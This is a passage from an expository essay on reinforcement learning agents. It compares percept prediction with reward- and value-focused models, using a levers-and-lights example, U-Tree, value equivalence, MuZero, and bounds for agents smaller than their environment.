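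| Rule learned | Log loss per step, in bits | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9 | 0.5 |
| Lights | 1 | 0.5 |
| Levers | 8 | 1 |
| Both (needs more memory) | 0 | 1 |

A predictor trained on log loss learns the lights rather than the levers, because learning the lights reduces its loss by eight bits per step and learning the levers reduces it by only one. The agent then earns no more than if it had learned nothing. Replacing the lights with random noise would do less harm, since no predictor could reduce its loss by modeling the noise.

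U-Tree, an algorithm from the 1990s that Veness and colleagues compared with their agent, distinguishes between histories only when this helps predict future reward. It did well in most of the games, and it can learn much faster because it has few states. But it has no theoretical guarantee, and it can settle on a poor set of distinctions and never recover.

In 2020, Christopher Grimm and colleagues made the idea exact with the value-equivalence principle. Let v be a function that gives every state a value. A model's estimate for taking action a in state s is

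r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′), summed over the next states s′

Two models are value equivalent if they give the same average estimates under every policy and value function in a chosen set. Suppose an action turns a lamp red or blue, and one model gives red a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.1. If both colours have a value of 5, the expected value of the next state is 5 in both models. If a new goal makes red worth 10 and blue worth 0, the expected value is 9 in the first model and 1 in the second.

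Under this principle, the model an agent needs depends on its objective. As the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models remain equivalent, and with a rich enough set only the true model is left. This fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues that an agent's competence at many goals determines the transition probabilities.

DeepMind's MuZero (2019) is the best-known example of a model trained in this way. It converts the board or screen into an internal state. For a series of imagined actions, it predicts the rewards, the value of the resulting position and the moves its search would favour. Training does not require the internal state to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although its planner had no access to the rules. It also set a record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

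MuZero therefore planned successfully without forecasting its observations, but its model, like AIQI's forecasts, may not transfer well to a new goal. Rewards can also provide little to learn from. In a task with a single reward after 1,000 steps, a percept predictor can compare 1,000 forecasts with what happened, while a predictor of immediate rewards is trained mostly on zeros.

### Agents smaller than their environment

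A small predictor may also have no correct hypothesis. Veness and colleagues prove a bound that covers this case. Over n steps, the expected total squared error of a mixture is at most

min over models ρ of [ ln(1/w(ρ)) + Dₙ(μ, ρ) ]

where w(ρ) is the model's initial weight and Dₙ(μ, ρ) is the relative entropy between the true environment μ and the model over those n steps. If the class contains μ, the second term is zero for that model and the total error stays finite. If even the best model adds 0.01 to the relative entropy at every step, the bound exceeds 10,000 after a million steps, so it no longer guarantees that the forecasts converge.

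Real agents are parts of a much larger world and may normally lack a correct hypothesis about it. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) models such an agent as a finite part of a computation. One of its example worlds is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that can simulate any computer and has more capacity than any agent within it.

They give the agent an objective called interactivity, which favours behaviour that is complex but predictable from past experience. They prove that the agent's capacity limits its interactivity, because it has to divide that capacity between complexity and predictability. In practice, they measure interactivity by how much lower the agent's prediction error is when it keeps learning than when it stops. Repeating one action forever scores zero because the agent predicts it perfectly either way, and random behaviour scores zero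 because learning doesn't help predict it. To score well, the agent has to keep producing new patterns that it can learn. In their experiments, deep nonlinear networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks did better as their capacity grew.

In this setting, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal, largely because the objective directly rewards continued learning. If the objective were only to maximize reward and one lever always gave the most reward, the agent could stop learning once it had found that lever. An agent in such a world always has more patterns to learn than it can store, so even with a larger memory it must choose which ones to keep.

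### Predicting before the goal is known

The case for putting prediction first is strongest when the designer does not yet know the agent's goal, because a percept model can be reused for a new goal. But an agent with limited resources still needs some idea of which goals are likely.

In the example with the levers and lights, suppose the agent must choose which rule to learn before it receives its goal. With probability q, it will earn 1 for each light pattern it names correctly, and otherwise it will earn rewards from the levers. Learning the lights gives an expected reward of q + 0.5(1 − q) per step. Learning the levers gives (1 − q) + q/256, because the agent would have to guess the lights. Learning the lights is better only if q is above about one third, but a predictor trained on log loss learns them whatever q is.

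The case for putting prediction first is therefore narrower when computation is bounded. It holds if the agent has enough capacity for the patterns that its likely goals involve, or if its training prioritizes those patterns. The agent must also be able to do enough planning to use its forecasts, which the simpler planner in Extended Tiger could not do.
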